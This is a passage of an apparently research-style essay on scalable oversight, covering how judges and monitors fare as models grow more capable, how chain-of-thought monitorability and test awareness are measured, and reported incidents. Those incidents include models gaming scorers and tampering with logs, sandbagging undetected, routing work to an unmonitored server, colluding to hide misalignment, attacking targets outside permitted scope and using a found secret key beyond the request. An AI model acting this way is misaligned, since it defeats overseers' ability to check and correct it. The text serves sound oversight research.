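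The researchers also need to measure how often the judge rejects correct outputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgments by language models on compliance tasks. Elaborate records of how the work was done made some judges confidently reject correct work, but didn't make the judges miss errors. If more capable models write more elaborate records, a judge's error detection rate could rise with capability just because the judge rejects more outputs overall, whether or not they are correct.

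### What published work has measured

Wang comes closest to this design under training pressure, with two overseen models and several frozen judges. He set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of right answers before training, and his figures give these error detection rates:

| Judge | 0.5B model, before and after training | 1.5B model, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 55%, 9% | 46%, 9% |
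| Qwen 3B | 74%, 14% | 64%, 22% |
| Qwen 7B | 84%, 53% | 78%, 46% |

Before training, all three judges caught fewer of the larger model's errors, so the slope was already negative without any opposition. This fits the earlier suggestion that better models stop making the easy mistakes first. After training, the slope was flat for one judge, positive for another and negative for the third. Someone who had measured only the trained models with the Qwen 7B judge might have blamed training for the negative slope, although nearly the same difference existed before training. Part of the difference after training comes from right answers that the grading program misread as wrong. Testing the argument therefore requires measuring how the slope changes between the honest condition and the trained one, with the same judge in both.

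The result can also depend on the threshold used. The larger model took 90 steps to get the Qwen 7B judge half fooled, and the smaller one took 192. At a threshold of 30% instead of half, they took 45 and 49 steps, which is no detectable difference. Researchers who picked the threshold afterwards could report either result, so they should set it in advance, as Wang did for his main comparisons.

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested the widest range of capability under training pressure, and oversight worked better on larger models. They trained five Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. A lie detector used each model's internal activations to flag suspicious answers, which went to a careful labeller. A careless labeller handled the rest. The simulated labellers preferred an undetected lie to the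 truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie 12% of the time. With detectors that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were undetected lies after training fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest.

This counts against the view that any pressure on the model destroys the trend. However, the researchers trained a new detector for each model and set its threshold to reach the chosen hit rate, so the experiment shows how models of different sizes respond to equally good detectors. It does not test whether one detector would stay equally good as the models improved. Canale (2026) notes in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* that the trend was robust only when detectors caught at least 80% of lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues also used a control worth copying: they adjusted training so that every model moved the same distance from its starting point, because a fixed penalty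 lets models of different sizes move by different amounts.

*FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how a judge's accuracy changed with the size of the agent, using agents that nobody had trained against the judge. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 judged four Qwen agents. It was right about 62% of the time with the 7-billion-parameter agent and 57% with the 72-billion one, though it did worst with the 32-billion one. The researchers then had the judging model answer only small factual questions and used a logic program to combine the answers. In their example, an agent books a flight that arrives on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March, and the program catches the mismatch whatever the agent says about its plan. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter judge detected deception by the 72-billion-parameter agent with over 90% accuracy. A panel of three frontier models decided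 what counted as deception, so these figures measure agreement with the panel. The result suggests that the effect of agent size on accuracy depends partly on whether the judge relies on the agent's explanations or on records of what it did.

The debate experiments test assigned opposition at several levels of capability, and Engels and colleagues add four games against instructed opponents. Kenton and colleagues tested a frozen judge at two strengths, with and without a critic, but trained only one overseen model. Almost no experiments cover strategic opposition. Nobody seems to have trained a series of increasingly capable models to hide an aim and then tested them all against the same judge. In a review of how risks change with scale, Canale found that most comparisons cover only two to five model sizes or mix models from different families.

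### Turning up the incentive to cheat

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking*, a project published in April 2025, varies the strength of opposition in a simplified form of the party game Codenames. A model sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A fixed program guesses words in order of similarity to the clue and stops at the first bad one. The model's true score is the number of good words guessed.

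The overseers are short programs with deliberate flaws. The negligent one ignores two of the four bad words, so it overrates clues that point to them. The biased one includes every word but underrates how similar two bad words are to the clue. The experimenters trained Llama 2 7B to get high scores from these overseers, and in some runs they also rewarded it for lowering the score that a flawless overseer would give. This extra reward has no effect when the flawed and flawless overseers agree, so it encourages the model only to exploit the flaw.

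The experiment compared three protocols. In the basic one, the overseer estimates the clue's score directly. In the second, a form of consultancy, the model lists the words it is aiming at and the overseer decides whether the program will guess them all. In the third, a critic trained alongside the model names a bad word that it says will come up first.

| Protocol and flaw | True score without incentive, with strong incentive | How often the overseer is right |
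|---|---|---|
| Basic, negligent | 2.78, 1.73 | 43%, 25% |
| Consultancy, negligent | 2.70, 2.35 | 71%, 67% |
| Critic, negligent | 2.95, 2.87 | 91%, 91% |
| Critic, biased | 2.60, 2.40 | 72%, 65% |

In the basic protocol, the negligent overseer's score fell only from 4.22 to 4.00, while the true score dropped by more than a third. With a milder flaw and half the incentive, the true score fell by about 0.65 and the overseer's by only 0.05. In both cases, the overseer's score would have given almost no warning. The critic protected against negligence, because the overseer no longer had to search for bad words, but not against bias, which affected the overseer's final judgement of the critic's claim.

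Much of consultancy's apparent robustness in the table came from the language model's failure to find the exploits. The experimenters replaced the model with a simple search that sampled many clues and kept the one with the highest reward. Against the negligent overseer, the strong incentive then cut the true score in consultancy from 2.16 to 1.09, and the overseer was right only 12% of the time. The experimenters suspect that the search also benefited from noise in the program that measures similarity.

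With the search, they also varied both the number of sampled clues and the strength of the incentive, testing every combination with the same overseer. The gap between the overseer's score and the true score widened as the number of samples grew. This design suits a test of the argument, but taking more samples increases selection on the overseer's score, which is not the same as making the model more capable. All the trained language models had 7 billion parameters.

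A commenter on the project pointed out that the game is an easy case for critics. The most damaging objection is always the bad word that determines the score, so a critic cannot win with a misleading one. The commenter also distinguished reward hacking from deliberate underperformance, and suggested rewarding the model for doing as badly as possible while keeping the overseer's score above a minimum. The model would then only have to pass inspection, which is closer to how a strategic model would behave. The commenter expected this model to exploit an overseer that the existing incentive left unharmed.

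### Scoring protocols by what they reward

Codenames gives every clue a true score, but researchers also need a way to compare protocols on ordinary questions. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that the judge's accuracy is the wrong measure. It describes a hypothetical protocol, OpenTrust, in which a model answers as it likes and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to over 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so a judge using OpenTrust would be over 90% accurate on them without any oversight.

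They propose the agent score difference. Let $p_T$ be the probability the judge gives the true answer after a model has argued for it, and $p_F$ the probability she gives the false answer after the same model has argued for that. Then

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_T - \log p_F.$$

If she believes the truthful model with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero and the model gains nothing by being truthful.

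In their demonstration, GPT-4o mini judged arguments from five stronger model set-ups on 100 mathematics problems. They used a squared-error score instead of a logarithmic one to avoid infinite values. The judge's own opinion, before any argument, scored 1.24. Debate raised the score to about 1.4, a single argument without questions left it almost unchanged at 1.23, and consultancy, in which the judge questions a consultant, lowered it to about 0.3.

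They also plotted the score difference against how persuasive each model was. The slope was positive for all four versions of debate (0.7 to 2.0) but ranged from −7.2 to 6.8 for consultancy. The steepest slope that looked reliable was 12.1, for a single argument with no opponent. With only five models, these slopes are very uncertain. Both measures also come from the same judge's probabilities, so they may be related for reasons unrelated to general capability. A crossed experiment would need a separate measure of capability, such as the share of problems each model solves alone.

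Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only if models can imitate honest and dishonest behaviour reasonably well when told to. They also suggest looking at the worst score differences instead of the average, since one piece of vulnerable code may be enough to cause a disaster. Human judges also have weak spots. According to the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, judges in the New York University story debates still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6 or 7% of questions after months of practice. The speaker considered it an open question whether some of these blind spots would survive any amount of training. A crossed experiment should therefore report detection separately for each kind of error.

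### Controls

Each experimental condition needs a deference baseline, which is the score of a judge that accepts everything the model says. *Confirmation Bias* found that human judges with help from a mostly correct model can score no higher than this baseline. The researchers should also record the judge's answer before she sees the model's, to measure what she contributes.

The correct answers must not appear in the judge's instructions or affect the reward, as in Zhou's hidden check. They should come from tests, proofs or experts where possible. A stronger model is a poor substitute, since the refusal trick in Liu and colleagues' study fooled the model whose scores served as the ground truth.

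After training, judges that were not used in training should assess the same model outputs as the training judge. If they catch the errors that the training judge misses, the model has learned that judge's weaknesses, and replacing the judge might be enough. If the other judges miss the same errors, replacing the judge will help much less.

To test strategic opposition, researchers need models with a known hidden behaviour. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes one method, in which van der Weij and colleagues fine-tuned models to hide a skill unless the user gave a password. The experimenters know what the model can do and when it is hiding the skill, so they can check whether the judge's verdicts are correct. Whoever runs the judge should not know which models have a hidden behaviour, or they will look harder at those.

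### How many tests are enough

Suppose a model attacks in each of 300 independent trials and the judge catches it every time. If the judge's true miss rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$, which equals 0.05 when $p \approx 0.01$. The researchers can therefore be 95% confident that the judge misses fewer than about 1% of such attacks. In general, $n$ trials without a miss give an upper limit on the miss rate of roughly $3/n$ at this confidence level.

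Now suppose the model attacks only once in 10,000 cases. The chance of seeing even one attack in 300 tests is

$$1 - 0.9999^{300} \approx 0.03,$$

or 3%. The researchers would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing one, and 3 million to collect 300 attacks. A company that accepted a million code changes from this model would meanwhile face about a hundred attacks. This is the practical reason for building models that attack on demand, since 300 attacks then take only 300 trials. If the judge misses fewer than 1% of them, and the rare attacks are no harder to catch than the built ones, at most about one of the hundred should get through.

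Measuring slopes takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two slopes at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment with two models and two conditions needs nearly 800 wrong outputs in each of its four cells. A model that is right 95% of the time must produce about 16,000 outputs to supply that many. Each cell also needs several training runs, because repeated outputs from one trained model don't show how much results vary between runs. In three of Wang's four runs with the larger model and the Qwen 7B judge, the model had half fooled the judge by step 90, but in the fourth it had not done so by step 150.

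All these calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and that the trials are independent. A model that recognises tests violates both assumptions. If it never attacks when it detects a test, 300 clean results put an upper bound on how often it attacks in tests, but not in use. And if unusually tidy file names reveal one test, they probably reveal all 300, which makes the 300 trials in effect a single trial. Running 30,000 more tests with the same file names would not help. Even a model instructed to attack could recognise the test and attack badly, which would make the judge's miss rate look lower than it is.

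### Whether a built adversary is good enough

Sceptics can object that a model trained to misbehave may be a weaker adversary than one that has acquired its own aims. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that producing reward hacking by reinforcement learning was harder than expected, probably because the Qwen 3 models used didn't readily generalise it from one coding problem to another. A judge's success against models that barely learned to cheat is weak evidence that it would succeed against stronger ones. Researchers can check for this problem by giving the adversary more attempts or a hint about the judge's flaws. If the adversary's success rate jumps, as it did in Codenames when a search replaced the language model, the original adversary was too weak to test the judge.

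A model fine-tuned to misbehave may also be a different kind of adversary from one that develops misbehaviour by itself. Fine-tuning can leave a narrow habit tied to one password, while a model with a general aim could adapt its behaviour to each new check. A detector that learned to recognise traces of the fine-tuning would then fail on the second kind of model. Researchers could investigate this by comparing built misbehaviour with misbehaviour that arose by itself. METR (2025), which evaluates AI systems, has released a dataset containing both. The best simple monitors ranked a reward-hacking run above a normal one 96% of the time, and a run in which the model deliberately underperformed above a normal one 91% of the time. If a monitor did equally well on natural and prompted examples of the same behaviour, the prompted ones would be a more credible substitute for the natural ones. However,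 the natural examples include only misbehaviour that somebody noticed.

The best reply to the objection is that failures remain informative. If a judge misses the faults of a crude adversary, a more capable model with aims of its own could use the same methods, so the failure is a reason not to rely on that judge. Canale planted a hidden behaviour in Qwen models at five sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. When the trainer knew what triggered the behaviour, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove it. Safety training that didn't cover the trigger failed to remove the behaviour at four of the five sizes. Since the planted behaviour was simple, such training may also fail to remove more sophisticated ones.

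The reply does not hold when a built adversary has advantages that a real one would lack. In Codenames, the model learned from the flawless overseer's score which tricks really did harm, but a strategic model in ordinary training would not have that score to learn from. If oversight fails against an adversary with that much help, an exploit exists, but a model without the help might not find it.

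In the crossed experiment, a fall in detection would therefore be stronger evidence than a rise. If detection fell with capability against built adversaries that had no special help, that would cast serious doubt on the favourable trend. If detection kept rising, the trend might be robust, or the adversaries might have been too weak or too unlike a strategic model. The trend would be more likely to be robust if the judge kept catching stronger adversaries when the experiment was repeated.

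## Signs that models have begun to work against their judges

Experiments with models built to act as adversaries can show that a judge is vulnerable, but not whether the models people use have started to exploit it. To find that out, developers have to watch those models for changes. Four possible signs are that a model's written reasoning reveals less, its behaviour depends on whether it recognises a test, its scores overstate its real performance, and it tries to influence the scorer instead of doing the task. All four can have harmless causes. By September 2026, researchers had reported some form of each in at least one of OpenAI's models.

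### Written reasoning that reveals less

Most current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model had to work out in writing how to hide a security hole in the login service, a reviewer who read its reasoning could see the plan. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from this reasoning. It depends on the monitor as well as the model, because a careless monitor can miss even an explicit statement of the plan.

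*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, warned that this advantage could disappear. Heavy training on final results might let the reasoning drift from readable English, and new designs might let models do more of it in internal numbers that nobody can read.

The first measurements were reassuring. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) examined the reasoning behind correct answers to hard problems. A language model scored whether a person could follow the reasoning (legibility) and whether it contained every step needed to reach the answer (coverage). The scores fell, as they should, when the researchers scrambled the reasoning or cut parts out. Five leading models of the time scored 97 to 100% for legibility and 95 to 99% for coverage. The researchers say that these figures describe what models do by default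 and cannot replace tests against a model that is trying to evade its monitor.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025) measured what a monitor can infer from a model's reasoning. In some tests, the experimenters add a hint to a question, and the monitor has to tell whether the hint influenced the answer. In others, it has to tell which steps the model took, or whether a program cheats. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reuses these tests, monitors that read the reasoning do substantially better than those that see only the model's actions, and generally do better when the reasoning is longer.

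The score for the hint tests can be too generous, as *Learning to Be Monitored* showed in October 2026. Suppose a model gives a certain answer in 30 of 100 runs without a hint and in 60 of 100 with it, and the monitor reports the hint's influence in 30 of those 60. The hint must have caused at least 30 of the 60 answers, but nobody can tell which. The monitor may have caught every one of them, or it may have flagged only the answers that the model would have given anyway. In general, if $R$ is the smallest share of the answers that the hint can have caused (here one half) and $s$ is the share that the monitor flags, its true detection rate lies between

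$$\max\left(0, \frac{s + R - 1}{R}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \min\left(1, \frac{s}{R}\right).$$

In the example, these limits are 0 and 100%, and the OpenAI tests use the upper one. The choice of limit can reverse a conclusion. After one kind of training, a small Qwen model's score on one task rose by 12 points when measured by the upper limit but fell by 6 points when measured by the lower.

#### Whether larger models rely on what they write

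A monitor gains little from reading reasoning that has no effect on the answer. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested whether models' answers depend on their written reasoning. The models tracked a series of swaps among four letters in four boxes, writing down the arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one of these arrangements with a wrong one and let the model continue. If the final answer followed from the wrong arrangement, the model was relying on what it had written. The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the altered step 16 to 18% of the time, and the largest, with 14 billion, followed it 97 to 100% of the time. Models from two other families showed the same rise.

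This is a favourable trend, but it comes from one artificial puzzle that the models could solve only by writing out their steps. Without written steps, even the best model did no better than chance on puzzles with four or more swaps. With only two swaps, success without written steps rose from 9% for the smallest tuned Qwen3 model to 58% for the largest. Larger models may therefore stop needing to show their working on tasks that once required it. This may explain why other work finds the opposite trend. Xin cites MonitorBench, a 2026 benchmark on which more capable models tended to be less monitorable, especially when the deciding information affected only the final answer and not the steps before it.

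#### What OpenAI reported about Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported the same day that its monitorability had fallen. In tests where nobody asked the model to hide anything, Astra's reasoning was less informative to monitors than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's at most reasoning lengths. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions usually did worse with Astra too. Monitors that saw only the actions did better. In one test, though, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, and Astra scored as easier to monitor because it hid them more clumsily.

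Most of the decline has an innocent explanation, which is that Astra writes less reasoning than Sol and sometimes none, much as a good student skips steps. When OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length, the gap mostly closed. It remained in two kinds of test, one on destructive actions and one in which a patient's opinion accompanies a health question. In these tests, the added information changed Astra's answers, but Astra justified them with reasoning that appeared unrelated to that information.

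Training a model to reason more briefly can make it harder to monitor, even without any pressure to hide its reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to reach correct answers in fewer words. After 200 steps, its monitorability on graduate-level science questions had dropped from 3.79 to 3.48 on a 0-to-4 scale that combines legibility and coverage. The researchers then rewarded reasoning that made the model's output easier to predict, which recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. Developers may therefore be able to reverse some of the decline if they accept longer reasoning.

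UK AISI's tests suggest that the length of task Astra can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer a version of the model that never reasons, but the result means that Astra could misbehave in more ways without having to write down a plan.

Astra's control over its written reasoning is harder to dismiss. OpenAI gave models ordinary exam questions along with an instruction about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning ran to about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. When told to think about anything except the history question it was given, Astra described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. A model with that much control could write innocent-looking reasoning for a monitor to read, at least on questions it can answer without working them out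 in writing.

In tests where it was told to evade its monitors, Astra sometimes did. It could underperform on purpose without alerting its monitors, even those built to detect this. When OpenAI told it to sabotage a copy of the company's systems during a normal coding job, Astra was much more likely than Sol to get past monitors that read only the model's reasoning. In one case it routed requests to an unmonitored server and described the change as a permitted test. However, it almost never got past a sensitive monitor that could also see its actions. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed for a task inside text about something else.

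OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the findings on evasion come largely from such instructed tests, so they are evidence of ability more than of inclination. The tests resemble the games in which Engels and colleagues told models to defeat an overseer. One exception is that Astra, in some cases, wrote disproportionately little reasoning when told only that a monitor would read it. OpenAI says Astra sometimes tried to evade monitoring just because it knew about it, which Sol did not do. This is a small effect in a test environment, but it is closer to what strategic opposition would look like than anything the model did under instruction.

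OpenAI doesn't know why Astra's control increased. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training, and it doesn't attribute the increase to the model's architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation between written words. The safety experts in the article worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. OpenAI says that if later models show similar declines, its current monitoring will probably soon give much less assurance against many forms of misbehaviour.

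### Behaviour that depends on recognising a test

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this share rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. The figures for Astra are higher than those for the earlier models:

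| Setting | Astra | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work | 9.6% | 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% | 27.7% for GPT-5.5 |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% | No figure |

A model that recognises a test is working against its judge only if it acts differently as a result. It may recognise the test just by reading carefully, since test environments are often odd. For example, a company's files may all date from the same minute. OpenAI therefore looks for two separate things in the model's reasoning. In "metagaming", the model thinks about how someone will grade or monitor it. In "oversight gaming", it also acts on those thoughts in a way that undermines the test. On these measures, Astra was sometimes better than Sol and sometimes worse.

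A rise in awareness can make a model look safer when its aims haven't changed. Let $w$ be the share of test runs in which it recognises the test, $b_t$ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and $b_u$ its rate in the others. The tester observes

$$w\,b_t + (1-w)\,b_u.$$

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves in 10% of other runs. If $w$, the share of test runs it recognises, rises from 3% to 50%, the observed rate of misbehaviour falls from 9.7% to 5%, and the tester might report that training has halved the problem.

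The same formula gives a rough idea of how much test awareness could explain in Astra's case. In the simulation of coding work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff, and Astra drew 53% fewer serious flags than Sol. Even if every run in which Astra mentioned a test was free of misbehaviour for that reason, the rise in such runs from 2.8% to 9.6% would account for a fall of only about 7%. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still drew about 57% fewer serious flags.

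Apollo's results are harder to interpret. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. If Astra had recognised the test half the time and behaved well for that reason, its rate would have been about 18%, half of Sol's. The awareness it expressed across Apollo's tests therefore cannot explain a drop to 0.17%. Unless Astra recognised this test far more often, or mostly without saying so, its behaviour in the task had really changed. Apollo was more cautious, concluding after three days of testing that, because of the high awareness, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence in either direction.

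Awareness of being tested can make bad results uninformative as well. UK AISI put Astra through simulated security exercises, and the model attacked targets outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be fake, and it sometimes spotted real errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the result is weak evidence of what it would do on a live network. UK AISI had not settled the question, but it noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated before going outside the permitted scope.

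All these measurements rely on the model writing down its suspicion. If models write less, measured awareness could fall while actual awareness rises, which would look like an improvement. A better method is to give the model the same task with and without signs of a test and compare what it does.

### Scores that outrun performance

Reward hacking makes a model's scores rise faster than its skill. Researchers can measure the gap by scoring the same attempts twice, once with automatic checks and once after someone has looked for cheating.

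In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks that it uses to estimate a model's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same set-up. In one task it designed its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

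| How METR treats a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The estimate changes more than twentyfold depending on how METR counts the same behaviour. Excluding the attempts doesn't solve this, because it leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It thought Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend.

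A higher count of cheating does not by itself show that a model is working against its judge. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A more capable model will also find more of the existing bugs in the tests, and better detection would raise the count even if the behaviour stayed the same. But Sol also used strategies that the tasks prohibited, and METR lists concealing misbehaviour among the model's overt faults, which is hard to explain as a misread instruction.

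Cheating can distort the favourable curves in the opposite direction from sandbagging, because it makes a model appear more capable than it is. Suppose a judge catches 60% of the errors of a model whose true horizon is 11 hours, but cheating raises the measured horizon to 270 hours. If researchers plot the result at 270 hours, the curve will suggest that the judge can handle far more capable models than it has ever faced. Researchers who draw such curves from automatic scores need to check how the models got those scores.

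### Effort spent on the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave three outside researchers six days on its premises to study how the agents had behaved and reasoned. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by METR and Redwood Research, a group that works on controlling untrusted AI.

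The report's most relevant finding is that the agents seem to have been trying to defeat a check they expected would reject answers obtained in a forbidden way. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole benchmark. This was enough to get the answers, but they then spent several days on coordinated research into how to make the scorer accept their cheats, which included attempts to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents in separate environments shared an unsanctioned message board.

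The agents in July behaved as the argument about opposition predicts, on a far larger scale than in any earlier experiment with a fixed judge. They studied their scorer, exchanged what they had learned and tried one approach after another, whereas the solver that posed as its own judge in DeepMind's study was using a trick that training had reinforced.

The setting partly explains this behaviour. Models in this benchmark are instructed to break into software, and many of the problems are extremely hard or impossible to solve as intended. An agent that has been told to hack and can't succeed honestly may treat the scorer as another system to get past. But people also give models hard tasks with imperfect checks in ordinary work, so the behaviour may not be confined to hacking exercises.

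The investigation was also limited because the researchers could not query the model responsible for most of the activity and depended heavily on another OpenAI model to read the enormous transcripts. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

OpenAI later built a test with a similar temptation. It took the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby service that models were not permitted to attack. At maximum effort and without its production safeguards, Sol attacked that service in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on such planted services, though it did penalise cheating in other tasks. It adds that two planted services are limited evidence about behaviour in other situations.

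### Reward within a task and lasting aims

A model can work against its judge to raise its score on the current task or to pursue a goal that lasts beyond it. In the earlier example of the code change to the login service, a model that seeks reward might tamper with the tests so that its faulty repair passes, and it would have nothing further to pursue once the change was approved. A model with a lasting goal might submit a perfect repair and leave itself a way to regain access later, and it would do so even if this reduced its reward.

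Developers would have to respond differently to these two kinds of model. Better scoring reduces what a reward seeker can gain by cheating, but it does much less to stop a model that is willing to earn its reward honestly until it has a chance to pursue another goal. Developers could in principle tell the two apart by removing the score and seeing whether the behaviour continues, or by looking for actions that serve the same goal across unrelated tasks.

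Most of what researchers had documented by autumn 2026 was reward seeking. Sol's cheating and the agents' work on the scorer both served the task at hand. The investigators found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to evade detection by people. In its simulation of coding work, OpenAI reserved the highest severity level for actions that were part of a broader misaligned plan, and neither Sol nor Astra triggered it in 54,218 tasks. Astra's serious flags were for overreaching to fulfill a request. For example, it found a secret key and used it to read messages while looking for the cause of duplicate notifications.

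But models have also coordinated in ways that we would not expect if they were simply seeking reward. According to METR, the incidents that OpenAI disclosed included attempts by Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. In the July incident, agents with separate tasks pooled their efforts, and some considered risking their own runs to help the rest. An agent seeking only its own score would have little reason to do that. Neither observation shows an aim that lasts beyond the episode.

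Reward seeking also makes training pressure harder to distinguish from strategic opposition. The agents in July planned around their scorer, as a strategic model would, although their goal apparently came from the task. If they had corrupted a judge's verdicts, those verdicts would be just as unreliable as if the agents had set out to oppose the judge.

### Why a missing sign is weak reassurance

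Most of these signs would appear in a reward seeker long before they appeared in a patient model with an aim of its own. Open cheating and days of work on a scorer are easy to notice, so a model that wanted people to trust it would avoid both. Its clean record would then be weak evidence that it was aligned.

METR found Sol's overt faults somewhat reassuring, because they suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It credited OpenAI with extensive monitoring and with not training against the model's written reasoning, since such training would have given the model an incentive to conceal its intentions. METR warned that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection.

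Astra, released about ten weeks later, received 34 serious flags in the simulated coding tasks, against 73 for Sol. The number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor notices. If Astra had misbehaved as often as Sol, a fall in the monitor's detection rate from 80% to 37% would have produced the same counts. A drop in detection is a real concern because OpenAI judged misalignment in those tasks from the written reasoning, which had become less informative in the meantime.

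Other results make it unlikely that the improvement is entirely illusory. In realistic workplace tests scored on the outcomes of the model's actions, Astra caused harm such as unauthorised purchases or leaked data in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for Sol. A model could fake this improvement too, by recognising the tests. For both improvements to be fake, however, it would have to deceive its monitors in one setting and recognise artificial tasks in the other, so some real improvement is the simpler explanation. It is uncertain how much of the difference is real.

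Even taken at face value, zero cases of a broader plan in 54,218 tasks give an upper limit on the rate of roughly one in 18,000, by the rule used earlier for tests without a miss. A million similar tasks could still contain up to about 55 cases, or 110 if the monitor would catch only half of them. These limits apply only if the model behaves in the simulation as it does in real work.

Developers can also make a sign disappear without removing its cause. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes how this could happen even when nobody trains on the reasoning directly. A developer reads a model's reasoning, finds a trick, fixes the flaw in the training environment that allowed it, and trains again. Over several rounds, only the tricks the model didn't write about survive.

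Anwar and colleagues show that the number of cheats a monitor catches can be a misleading measure of how much a model cheats. They started with a small model that had already learned in training to cheat on programming tests while evading a monitor of its reasoning. It cheated 86% of the time, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. After training that made its reasoning more informative, the model cheated 27% of the time, and the monitor caught 37% of the cheating. The number of cheats caught per 1,000 programs rose from about 12 to about 99, so someone who counted only those would have concluded that the model had become much worse.

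An absence of alarms is stronger evidence of good behaviour when the same monitor has recently caught planted misbehaviour by the same model. In OpenAI's tests of Astra, its sensitive monitor caught nearly all the sabotage Astra was instructed to commit when it could see the model's actions, so a lack of alarms from that monitor is some evidence that no similar sabotage is taking place. The monitors designed to catch deliberate underperformance missed it in Astra, so a lack of alarms from them is almost no evidence that the model is doing its best.
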